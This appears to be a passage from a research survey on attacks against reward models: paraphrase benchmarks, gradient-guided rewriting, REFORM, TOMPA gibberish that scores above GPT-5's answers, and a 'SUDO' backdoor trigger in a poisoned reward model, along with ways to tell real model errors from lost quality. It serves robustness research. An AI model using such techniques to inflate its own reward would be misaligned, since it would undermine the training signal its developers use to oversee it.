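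Hauser and colleagues trained on far more TextFooler examples. With about 103,000, TextFooler's success on AG's News fell from 85.0% to 56.2%, but with about 179,000 on Yelp it rose from 90.5% to 95.1%. Success on Yelp fell to 29.8% when they instead replaced important words during training with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, which took about nine hours rather than 57. Many of those replacements must have been poor synonyms too. The gain may come partly from familiarity with rare words, since the substitutes that TextFooler chose on Yelp had appeared a median of 19 times in the training set, compared with 4,240 for the words they replaced.

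## The case for rewriting passages with a large language model

Most of the faults that readers found in word swaps come from changing one word while the rest of the sentence stays fixed, so supporters of rewriting conclude that the single word is the wrong unit to change. In "Keep a record of your blood pressure and see a doctor if it stays high", "record" has no synonym in the right sense, so a strict word-substitution attack can't change it. A person could reword the sentence as "Note down your blood pressure readings and see a doctor if they remain high". Single swaps can't reach that version, because changing "it" to "they" breaks the grammar unless "stays" changes too.

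An attacker can instruct a large language model to rewrite a passage while keeping its meaning, but can't give a masked language model such instructions. Rewritten passages also resemble the answers a reward model scores in training, which differ in phrasing throughout.

The rewriting methods researchers have tried differ in how much they use the reward model. Some reword text without it, some use its gradients to choose which words to rewrite, and some write a new answer while checking the reward score at every step.

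### reWordBench: rewording without consulting the reward model

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the preference pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark on which the best reward models rank at least 95% of pairs correctly. They then counted how often each model still ranked the chosen response first. They compared rankings because some transformations, such as wrapping both responses in quotation marks, could justifiably lower both scores.

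Nine of the transformations use fixed templates. One appends an empty phrase such as "and true is true", and another pastes the chosen response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and a missing word. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one.

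Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven return scores and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which read both responses and pick one.

In the paper's opening example, changing a few words of the input without changing its meaning makes Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the leading reward models, reverse its preference. This example shows only that such a reversal can happen, while the accuracy figures show how often wording matters.

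For the paraphrase transformation, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, reworded the prompt and both responses, with instructions to keep the style and leave the meaning completely unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under this and other transformations, with negative numbers indicating gains.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | URM Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | Skywork-Critic Llama 70B |
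|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Translation to Spanish and back, five times | 15 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| One random word deleted | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbouring-key typos in 30% of words | 4 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 32 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 32 |
| Quotation marks added | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chosen response placed before the prompt | 9 | 43 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
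| Misleading comments in code | 71 | 71 | 40 | 41 | 57 |

A loss of 16 points means that the ranking changed for at least 16% of the pairs, and for more if some wrong rankings became right. Rewording reduced these models' accuracy far more than deleting a word did. The comparison is uneven, since a paraphrase can change nearly every word and a random deletion usually removes something unimportant. The most accurate of the seven scoring models was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations.

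Paraphrasing is still mild compared with the average of the other transformations, which include writing prompts in a letter-shifting cipher. Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the usual way. Paraphrasing lowered its score by 5.0 points on ordinary conversations and 6.6 on harder ones, while the other transformations lowered it by an average of 15.9 and 17.1 points, respectively. Paraphrasing had a larger effect only on safety prompts, where it lowered the score by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for the other transformations.

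#### What the paraphrase results leave open

Llama reworded the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in each pair, so a changed ranking could come from any of the three. A drop in score also has no simple interpretation, because each prompt adds its own offset to the scores, and the offsets no longer cancel when the prompt changes.

In the printed example, paraphrasing the rejected response preserves the ranking. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the rejected response lists three: "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Llama rewrote this as "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins." The paraphrase no longer calls the animals common, but it is still the worse answer because it lists three.

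Wu and colleagues did only light checks on whether the altered texts kept their meaning. They required back-translated texts and texts with a missing word to have a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, but earlier tests suggest that this filter will pass many antonyms. For paraphrases, they relied on the instruction to Llama. They say the results were reasonable in some small manual checks, but that they can't guarantee the meaning is the same.

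Wu and colleagues use the same 28 transformations on every reward model. They expect that transformations tailored to a particular model would do more damage.

### Gradient-guided paraphrasing, step by step

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes one such tailored attack, which combines the gradient measure of word importance with rewriting by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker starts from a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly and does not change the prompt.

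1. Score both responses. If the chosen response no longer leads, stop and report a flip.
2. Compute the importance of every token in each response:

   importance(t) = ‖ ∂R / ∂emb(t) ‖

Here emb(t) is the vector that represents token t, R is the reward score, and the double bars denote the length of the gradient.
3. Select the five most important tokens in each response.
4. Ask GPT-4o to edit each response at those positions without changing its meaning, for example by substituting synonyms.
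5. Repeat from step 1 with the new texts, for at most 15 rounds.

The attack fails if the ranking is unchanged after the last rewrite. The pseudocode takes the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the other response's score, instead of the gradient of each response's own score, but the importances are the same. A word in one response doesn't affect the other's score, so the two gradients can differ only in sign, which doesn't change their length.

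The attack needs 32 scorings, two for each of 16 checks, while TextFooler would need roughly 1,000 for a 200-word answer. But the attacker also needs the reward model's weights and up to 30 calls to GPT-4o.

The main difference from a greedy word-substitution attack is that the attacker never chooses between candidates. The attacker uses gradients to select the positions to change and gives them to GPT-4o without any scores. Each round builds on the previous edits whether or not they helped, and the attacker uses the score only to decide when to stop. If the chosen response starts with a small lead, random variation over 15 rounds could erase it. Rewriting at random positions for the same number of rounds would show how much the gradients contribute.

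#### Flip rates

The experiments covered four reward models. Two are recent Skywork models built on Llama and Qwen3, and the third, Beaver, was trained for safety. The fourth is a model whose developers poisoned a tenth of its training examples for research on backdoors.

The first dataset, Anthropic HH, supplied 2,312 response pairs that people had ranked for harmlessness. The second, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Its chosen responses are the dataset's best answers, and its rejected responses are answers from two older Llama models that an automatic measure scored as too different from the reference answers.

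The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack and the share of correctly ranked pairs that gradient-guided paraphrasing flipped.

| Reward model | HH, correct before | HH, flipped | TruthfulQA, correct before | TruthfulQA, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
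| Poisoned model 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

On HH, the less accurate a model was initially, the more of its correct rankings flipped. Beaver ranked only 53% of the pairs correctly, little better than guessing, so the score margins in many of its correct rankings were probably small. The TruthfulQA figures are harder to interpret. Three of the models gave the higher score to the answer labeled wrong in most pairs, so the labels may often be wrong, or the scores may depend mostly on something other than truth. The flip rates are also based on few cases, with Beaver's 60.0% coming from 93 flipped pairs.

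These rates are well below the 80% to 95% that TextFooler achieved against BERT classifiers, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An attack that appended a warning to the chosen response and an endorsement to the rejected one did slightly worse than paraphrasing on HH against three of the models, but much better against Beaver, where it flipped 76.0% of the correct rankings.

#### Does the alcohol example keep its content?

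The paper prints one paraphrased pair in full. A user writes that they feel much better when they get drunk. The chosen response says the user seems to drink to calm down, and suggests getting in touch with their emotions and trying deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol. The rejected response expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without alcohol. After the rewrite, the reward model preferred the rejected response.

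Like the chosen response, the new version links the drinking to stress and recommends exploring feelings, deep breathing and mindfulness. But it opens with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". "Wow" sounds startled, or even mocking, to someone who has just admitted to heavy drinking, and "go-to" makes the habit sound casual. Someone who cares about tone could fairly rate the answer lower for this, but few people would then prefer a reply that congratulates the user on their drinking.

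The rejected response changes less. "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" becomes "It's good to hear you're finding enjoyment in your alcohol consumption". Its question is now about days when the user chooses not to drink, which implies that there are such days.

On balance, the flip looks like a mistake by the reward model, but part of the drop in the chosen response's score is fair. The edits are also far from local, since the longest run of words shared by the old and new versions of the chosen response is "like alcohol is".

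The attack relies only on its instruction to GPT-4o to preserve meaning. The program extracts the rewrite from a marked part of the reply, which keeps out stray comments, but the algorithm never compares the rewrite with the original. Each round starts from the last rewrite, so small shifts in meaning can add up, as they do in TextFooler. The paper's definition of instability requires that people still prefer the same response, but the algorithm doesn't test this.

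### REFORM: writing a low-scoring good answer from scratch

An attacker can also write a new answer instead of editing an existing one. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, searches token by token for good answers that the reward model scores too low, then uses them to retrain the model. An answer succeeds if it scores below the rejected response of the same pair, and it doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original chosen response.

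The tokens come from the aligned language model, whose likely next words should lead to a good answer:

1. Take the five most probable next tokens from that model.
2. Add each of them to the unfinished answer and score the result with the reward model.
3. Keep the token that does best on a formula that combines a low score with fluency.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete.

Ideally the attacker would choose the token that leads to the lowest score for the finished answer, but that would require averaging over every possible continuation. The attacker scores the unfinished text instead, a shortcut that Pathmanathan and Huang call theoretically imperfect but workable. A 250-token answer takes about 1,250 scorings, roughly as many as a TextFooler attack on an answer of similar length.

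One of the paper's diagrams illustrates the idea with a request for instructions to make a bomb. The aligned model's likely openings include "It's dangerous" and "It's DANGEROUS". The reward model scores the capitalized version lower, so the attack continues from it and ends with a refusal that has words in capitals. The refusal is still safe, but the attack has found that capitalization can lower the reward model's score, and no synonym source would have suggested that change.

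#### The sign of the fluency term

The formula in step 3 chooses the token t that minimises

r(x, y + t) + α · log π(t | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer so far, r is the reward score, π is the aligned model's probability for the token and α is a weight. Pathmanathan and Huang added the second term because minimising the score alone can produce incoherent text.

With a positive α, the printed formula does the opposite and favors unlikely tokens. The logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability falls, so a less likely token gets a lower total and is selected. In this invented example, two tokens have the same reward score and α is 0.05.

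| Next token | Probability | Score | Total as printed | Total with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.365 | 0.435 |
| AttaCK | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.170 | 0.630 |

The formula selects the candidate with the lowest total, which is "AttaCK" with the printed plus sign and "attack" with a minus sign. The plus sign is correct in the companion formula for bad answers with high scores, which selects the largest total, and it may have been copied from there. The first version of the paper, *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), gives the same formula. The experiments could still have used the intended sign, through a negative α or a correction in the code.

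Limiting the choice to five tokens keeps the text readable even with the wrong sign, but only where several continuations are plausible. If the model gives "attack" a probability of 99% after "cyber", the other four tokens share at most 1%, and some of them will be nonsense. The fluency term matters most in such cases. Raising the limit from five to ten or more turned up more wrongly scored bad answers but made the text less readable.

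#### Garbled answers and how the judges rated them

The published low-scoring answers are often garbled. For a prompt asking how to attack a financial institution, both responses in the original pair offer help, and they score 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM's answer refuses, warning against a "CybeaR AttaCK Because It is IleaGAl", and scores −1.21. A refusal is the safer reply, so the reward model has probably ranked the three answers wrongly, but some of the drop in score is justified because the refusal is badly written.

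Another example is harder to defend. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the chosen response suggests glitter or confetti. REFORM's answer refuses, apologises and includes nonsense such as "bad rabbbiath". It scores −3.56, and the chosen response scores 3.23. Most people would also prefer the chosen response, so the low score looks right.

Such an answer can pass as a good one because the check tests only whether it is about as harmless as the original response, not whether it is equally useful. In the current version, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and an answer counts as the right kind if its rating is close to that of the original. The first version used Gemini alone.

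A separate readability measure is (400 − P) / 400, where P is the text's perplexity under GPT-2. A text with a perplexity of 100 still scores 0.75.

#### Why the simpler rewrites failed on good answers

Both baselines that failed on preferred responses consisted of prompting a large language model. Pathmanathan and Huang tried them on 512 test pairs from each of two datasets, using reward models built on Mistral 7B.

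The random baseline prompts the model for "a random perturbation" of the text without giving it a goal. A capable model tends to return fluent text, which may well keep a good score.

The attribute-based baseline asks the rewriter to change a named quality that may explain the reward model's preference. The prompt includes the scores of the two original responses, but the rewriter gets no score for its own edit and so can't adjust it. When editing a preferred response, the template also asks the rewriter to make it a worse answer than the rejected one, so the reward model is right to give a successful edit a lower score.

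Pathmanathan and Huang argue that wrong scores depend on the particular reward model, so general rules of thumb miss many of them. Their results fit that view, but the template's wording may have caused part of the failure.

### What rewriting gives up

A rewrite can show that the reward model responds to wording, but its most obvious drawback is that it doesn't show which wording. After a word-substitution attack with three swaps, a researcher can undo each swap and see which one lowered the score. A rewrite like the alcohol answer changes the tone, sentence structure and vocabulary together, and undoing one change may leave a sentence that no longer works.

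Rewriters can also leave their own style in the text. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a small classifier used features extracted from the reward model's internal activations to tell flipped HH pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy. The researchers repeated the test on rewrites by Claude, because the classifier could have learned GPT-4o's writing habits. The reward model may be reacting to the same habits, in which case the flips reflect how GPT-4o writes more than the effect of paraphrasing in general.

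Supporters of WordNet valued its independence from the attacked model, and rewriting weakens that too. Llama 3 paraphrased the texts in reWordBench, and eight of the ten reward models tested there also come from the Llama 3 family. The other two, InternLM2 and the Gemma-based Skywork model, lost 8 and 15 points to paraphrasing, so the table above shows no obvious effect of belonging to the same family as the paraphraser.

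The main difficulty with this method is that it relies on the rewriting model to judge whether the meaning is preserved. A word-vector threshold is crude, but anyone can inspect it, and researchers can calibrate it against readers' judgments, as Morris and colleagues did for TFAdjusted. An instruction to keep the meaning has no threshold to adjust, and even a capable model can fail to follow it.

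For a robustness test, Pathmanathan and Huang asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to lengthen a chosen response that called wearing a burka each woman's own decision. Llama combined the user's question and the response into one very long sentence, which begins "What is your opinion, if I may be so bold as to inquire" and breaks off unfinished. The new text no longer answers the question, and the score fell from 4.6 to −15.4, a larger drop than in any of the invented or published examples above.

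## When a lower reward score shows a mistake by the model

Llama's long sentence about the burka lost 20 points, but it deserved a lower score because it no longer answered the question. The size of a drop alone therefore doesn't show whether the reward model made a mistake or correctly gave a worse response a lower score.

Researchers who work on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a text as AI-generated, treat a drop in reward score as lost quality, whereas someone attacking the reward model would usually treat it as the model's error. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) uses the change in a text's score under Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, to estimate how much a watermark harms the text. On text from a small Gemma model, one standard watermark lowered the score by 9.1 points, and the paper's own watermark lowered it by 1.3. Harel-Canada and Sahai also warn against relying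 on a single measure. Another watermark lowered the score by only 0.2 points on a larger Gemma model, although a separate test suggested that its text was repetitive.

### Splitting a score drop into two parts

Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a true quality q, in the same units as the score, and that putting q into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the share of people who prefer one response to another. The rest of the score is the model's error, e:

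r(x, y) = q(x, y) + e(x, y)

If the attacker changes y to y′, the score drop is

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = [q(x, y) − q(x, y′)] + [e(x, y) − e(x, y′)].

The first bracket is the quality lost in the edit. The second is the change in the model's error, and only this change is evidence of a mistake.

Human choices can help separate lost quality from model error in a score drop, which the reward model's output alone can't do. If 60% of readers prefer the original, the edit lowered quality by about ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, so a score drop of 2.0 includes about 1.6 points of error. The estimate needs many readers, because if the 60% came from only ten people, the true loss could plausibly be between −0.8 and 1.6 points.

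The model's mistake can also be in its score for the original answer. Attackers usually start from answers that the reward model scores highly or ranks correctly, and it overrates some of these. Almost any rewording of an overrated answer may bring its score closer to the correct one, in which case the attacker's choice of words hardly matters.

### What a search for the largest fall picks

Suppose an attacker has twenty candidate words for one position in an answer. Sixteen leave the answer's quality unchanged, and four reduce it by exactly 1 point, as "platter" or "date" might in the blood-pressure answer. For each candidate, the change in the model's error adds a random amount to the score drop, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The drops then range from −1 to 1 for the harmless candidates and from 0 to 2 for the damaging ones. The attacker scores all twenty and keeps the one with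 the largest drop.

The search picks a damaging candidate about 96% of the time, although only four of the candidates (20%) are damaging. Each damaging candidate has an even chance of lowering the score by more than 1, and no harmless candidate can lower it that much. All four damaging candidates fail to do so in only one of 16 searches on average, and even then one of them causes the largest drop about a third of the time.

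The table shows how the result depends on the reward model's accuracy. It splits the average drop in score into the part the answer deserved and the part caused by the model's error.

| Largest possible error | Damaging word picked | Average drop | Deserved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 point | 96% | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 3 points | 63% | 3.15 | 0.63 | 2.52 |

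The model in the first row makes no mistakes, but an attacker who counts every drop of 1 point as a success would report a 100% success rate against it. Without the four damaging candidates, the average drop would be zero for that model and 0.88 for the model in the second row. The 0.88 drop reflects a real weakness, but the unfiltered search makes it look nearly twice as large.

Filters have to be very good to prevent this. If just one of the twenty candidates is damaging, the search against the second model would still pick it 55% of the time. Most attacks also make several swaps, and with four damaging candidates at each position, the chance that three swaps are all harmless is less than one in 10,000.

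A large score drop under the naive synonym attack is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is fragile. Human readers rejected most WordNet swaps, so the search can probably choose from many that make the text worse, and these would also cause a large drop in an accurate model's score.

### Lowering a score and raising one

When an attacker lowers a score, lost quality explains part of the fall, which makes the model's error hard to isolate. This difficulty mostly disappears when an attacker raises the score of a bad answer. The rise is the change in quality plus the change in the model's error. A careless edit rarely improves an answer, so the change in error usually accounts for at least the whole rise. An attacker who wants high scores also doesn't have to preserve meaning, because a garbled bad answer is still bad.

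Zhang and colleagues went further with TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which produces gibberish. A language model writes a response as a list of token numbers, and the attacker translates the numbers back into text with the wrong vocabulary. One version reads a Qwen model's numbers with a Llama model's vocabulary, or the reverse, and the other uses a randomly shuffled vocabulary. The reward model scores the resulting nonsense, and the attacker needs only these scores to train the language model, through reinforcement learning, to get higher ones.

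Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 100 prompts with eight responses each. They counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model, average score | Success | Qwen-based model, average score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
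| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100.0% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's text repeats programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. The reward model gave this text 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. GPT-5's story is clearly better, so human ratings aren't needed to show that the model ranked the two wrongly.

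The scores also changed in a way that quality can't explain. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the Llama-based model's gibberish after 1,792 tokens, it averaged about 7 points, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30, even though the added text was also meaningless.

When an attack raises a score and the text stays readable, it is harder to tell whether the reward model made a mistake, because some edits do improve an answer. Harel-Canada and Sahai found that paraphrasing raised the scores of texts with a standard watermark by 4.4 and 2.7 points on the two Gemma models, and they attributed this to a real gain in quality. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a similar problem with training a language model too long against a reward model. The answers were often good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting, so their high scores were not clearly wrong.

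TOMPA shows that a reward model can badly overrate nonsense, but a separate test is needed to show whether it underrates good answers when their wording changes.

### Score drops and preference flips

A preference flip can also be correct, even though the rejected response provides a natural threshold for the drop in score. Suppose people's choices imply that the chosen response is 1.0 point better than the rejected one, while the reward model scores it 1.5 points higher. The table shows three hypothetical edits to the chosen response.

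| Edit | Quality lost | Score drop | Error | Model's ranking flips | People's ranking flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | no | no |
| B | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | yes | no |

If we count flips, B and C are successes and A is not. But B damaged the answer so much that people would now prefer the other one, so the model's new ranking is right. A exposed a larger error than B without changing any ranking. Whether we count changes in ranking or measure drops in score, the result is misleading unless we also measure how much quality the answer lost.

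#### Editing both responses

Wu and colleagues avoid measuring it by transforming both responses and comparing the rankings. If the transformation costs each response the same quality d, the true gap between them doesn't change:

(q_chosen − d) − (q_rejected − d) = q_chosen − q_rejected

People would still rank the pair the same way, so a flip in the model's ranking must be an error, whatever the size of d. This reasoning works for edits that affect both texts alike, such as extra spaces around punctuation, but not for a word-substitution search, which looks for the most damaging word in one text and won't necessarily damage the other equally.

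Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores drastically but barely affected how accurately the model ranked responses. They warn that this may make training unstable, because a system in training learns from the scores themselves. They treat the accuracy losses as a lower bound on the harm.

#### Requiring that people's ranking holds

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* counts a pair as unstable only if people still prefer the same response after the edit, which rules out edit B. This is the right condition, but nobody can observe people's true preferences directly, so applying it means asking people about the edited pairs. The definition also requires only one such edit per pair, so a longer search will find more unstable pairs in the same model.

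Even with simple edits, it can be unclear whether the condition holds. In one example from the paper, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The researchers appended a warning to the preferred answer, August 2, 1776, that the response may be harmful or misleading. They appended an assurance to the other answer, July 4, 1776, that the response is helpful and safe. The reward model then switched its preference. The dates hadn't changed, but a reader who didn't know the answer might have switched too.

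The paper's backdoor test avoids this problem by inserting the meaningless trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt and leaving both responses unchanged. In the reward model trained on poisoned data, the trigger flipped 92.5% of the correct rankings on the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. Neither response got worse, so all of these flips are errors. Word swaps in a response can't show this as clearly, because they may also change its quality.

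### Checking against a second scorer

Another option is to replace human readers with a scorer that the researcher trusts more than the attacked model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* calls this the gold reward and counts an attack as successful if the two scorers rank a pair of responses in opposite orders:

R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) while R_gold(x, y₁) < R_gold(x, y₂)

In one experiment, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label the training data, then trained smaller reward models on those labels and attacked them. The large model's scores were the gold reward, and so were correct by definition.

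They warn that similar texts can meet this criterion by chance, which matters for word substitution. If a swap leaves the quality almost unchanged, each scorer gives the two texts nearly equal scores, and small errors decide which text scores higher. If those errors were independent, the scorers would disagree about half of such pairs, and the disagreements would not be evidence of anything important about the attacked model.

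Under the stricter criterion, the attacked model must score the response above the model's average for ordinary responses to the prompt, while the response's gold reward must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average gold reward. The researchers describe this cutoff as the bottom 5% of responses, although for a normal distribution it would be about the bottom 2.5%.

They also used TextFooler to try to raise scores. It succeeded on 18.8% of 128 test prompts under the ordinary criterion and on none under the strict one. Their own attack, which trains a language model to write high-scoring bad responses, succeeded on every test prompt under both criteria. TextFooler's successes were therefore either near-ties or errors too small for the strict criterion. The result doesn't show which, because swapping a few synonyms in an ordinary answer will rarely turn it into one of the worst.

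The strict criterion can be reversed for attacks that lower scores. An attack would then count only if the attacked model scored the edited answer far below its average for the prompt while the gold reward still scored it above average. This would exclude most of the damaging candidates in the twenty-word example, if the damage lowered the gold reward enough.

#### How much the second scorer matters

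Changing the second scorer can affect the result more than changing the attack. When the researchers attacked three leading reward models, they had no gold reward, so they used judges instead. Four people rated 50 pairs per method, and two large language models compared pairs from 128 prompts. A language model's preference counted only if it chose the same response in both orders. The table shows TextFooler's success rate according to each judge.

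| Attacked reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 19.6% | 56% | 2% |
| Nemotron, Llama 70B | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B | 17.9% | 38% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 judged 28 times as many attacks on the Skywork model successful as Llama 405B did. Human judgments fell between the two in every row of the results table, so neither model was a reliable substitute for people. The researchers also note that the texts that fool the attacked model may fool the language models judging them.

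A second scorer has its own error, e′, so subtracting its drop in score from the attacked model's drop leaves the change in the attacked model's error, e, minus the change in e′. If both models learned the same error from similar training data, these changes cancel and the check misses the mistake. If their errors are unrelated, the second scorer adds noise to the result.

Disagreement between two scorers is also a poor guide to quality in ordinary text. In the controlled experiment, the researchers trained two reward models that differed only in the random seed and measured how their disagreement correlated with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses written by the researchers' trained attacker. An answer with three swapped words is much closer to an ordinary response than to that attacker's output, so small disagreements over word swaps deserve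 little weight.

### Random edits as a control

A researcher can also make the same number of random swaps, using the same candidates and constraints, and compare the average drop in score with the drop the search found. The comparison shows whether the model reacts to the particular words the search chose or to editing in general.

Comparing the search with random swaps doesn't show whether the model's reaction is a mistake. In the twenty-candidate example, a random swap lowers quality by 0.2 points on average, because four of the twenty candidates lower it by 1 point each. Each model's errors average zero across the candidates, so the average drop in score from a random swap is 0.2 for all three models. Against the model that makes no errors, the search finds a drop of 1.0, five times the random average, even though the whole drop reflects a real loss of quality.

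The control is much more informative when a researcher already knows the quality of both sets of texts. TOMPA's optimised gibberish and a string of random tokens are equally worthless as answers, yet they scored 43.78 and −3.42 on average with the shuffled vocabulary, so the whole gap comes from the reward model's errors. The random tokens' low score also shows that the model does not give high scores to everything unfamiliar. For word swaps, the equivalent is to have people approve the candidates first, then compare a searched choice with a random one from the approved words. In the example with errors of up to 1 point, the drop would be 0.88 for the searched choice and zero for the random one.

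### Scores that don't move when they should

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would be useless, but it would pass every test that looks only for excessive reactions, because its scores would never drop and its rankings would never reverse. Wu and colleagues likewise say that a robustness measure needs a measure of quality beside it. In the decomposition, the constant-score model's error exactly offsets any lost quality, so if an edit removes 1 point of quality, the error rises by 1 point and the score does not change.

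In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test for this failing called contrast instructions. Each example has two prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" ("Random Access Memory") and the same question about ROM ("Read-Only Memory"). To find such examples automatically, they took prompts from four datasets and kept pairs whose sentence vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the prompts would look alike without meaning the same thing.

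Response consistency is how often the model scores a prompt's own answer higher than the other prompt's answer. Instruction consistency is how often it scores an answer higher with the answer's own prompt than with the other prompt. The table shows the averages over the four datasets.

| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reward model built on LLaMA 7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
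| People (estimated) | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The reward model did little better than guessing. The human estimate is rough, since it comes from a majority vote by three of the researchers on 100 examples. The second column is also weaker evidence against the model than the first, because it compares scores under different prompts, which may not be on the same scale. A model could therefore rank responses well and still do badly on it. Response consistency avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

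That reward model started from a 2023 language model, and newer reward models may do better on this test. More recent evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of a whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) say that rephrasing should barely change these models' scores, while corrupting the logic should lower them substantially. They tested a Skywork model and a Qwen model for mathematics, using edits written by GPT-4o.

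Both models met the first condition, with changes below 0.1 for the vast majority of rephrased solutions, so a test made only of paraphrases would have rated both as excellent. But they failed the second condition in different ways. When Tiwari and colleagues attached a solution to an unrelated question, the Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model lowered some scores by a full point and left many others almost unchanged, while the Skywork model reacted more weakly overall.

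*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that sensitivity to rewording and miscalibration can occur separately in vision-language reward models, which judge a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. Some models were accurate on average but changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded, and others kept the same verdict but were systematically miscalibrated.

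A swap test therefore needs edits that make a response worse as well as edits that don't, and people should decide which are which before the test. In the invented scores for "This medicine is safe for children", replacing "safe" with "harmless" lowered the score by 0.8 points, and replacing it with "unsafe" lowered it by 2.6. If retraining cut both drops to 0.1, a test that used only "harmless" would show a large gain in robustness, even though the model would now score a dangerous falsehood almost as highly as the truth.

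## Which kind of substitution fools reward models with the fewest edits

In the closest published test, swaps proposed by a masked language model fooled reward models in fewer steps than the other edits tried. But the attacks in that test were meant to raise the scores of bad answers, and none used synonyms from a dictionary or word vectors. No published study appears to compare synonym-based and context-aware swaps on the same reward model. The rest of the evidence comes from one run of TextFooler on reward models and from attacks on related scorers, such as translation metrics.

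### Three kinds of edit against the same reward models

Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and edited the rejected responses until they outscored the chosen one. They used only prompts on which every model under test originally ranked the chosen response first, so each successful attack changed the ranking.

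The comparison covered three kinds of edit. Character and word edits insert, delete or swap letters, or duplicate, delete or swap words, without regard to meaning. Gradient-guided swaps, from the HotFlip method, use the reward model's weights to estimate which new token would raise the score most. Masked-model swaps hide a word and replace it with one that ModernBERT-large, a masked language model, predicts in its place. All three used the same beam search of up to 512 steps, which kept 16 versions of the text and tried 16 variants of each at every step.

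They ran the same attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and on two kinds of search model. Retrievers find passages for a query, and rerankers sort them. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Target | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their reward model, 3B | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |
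| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |
| Retriever | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| Reranker | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |

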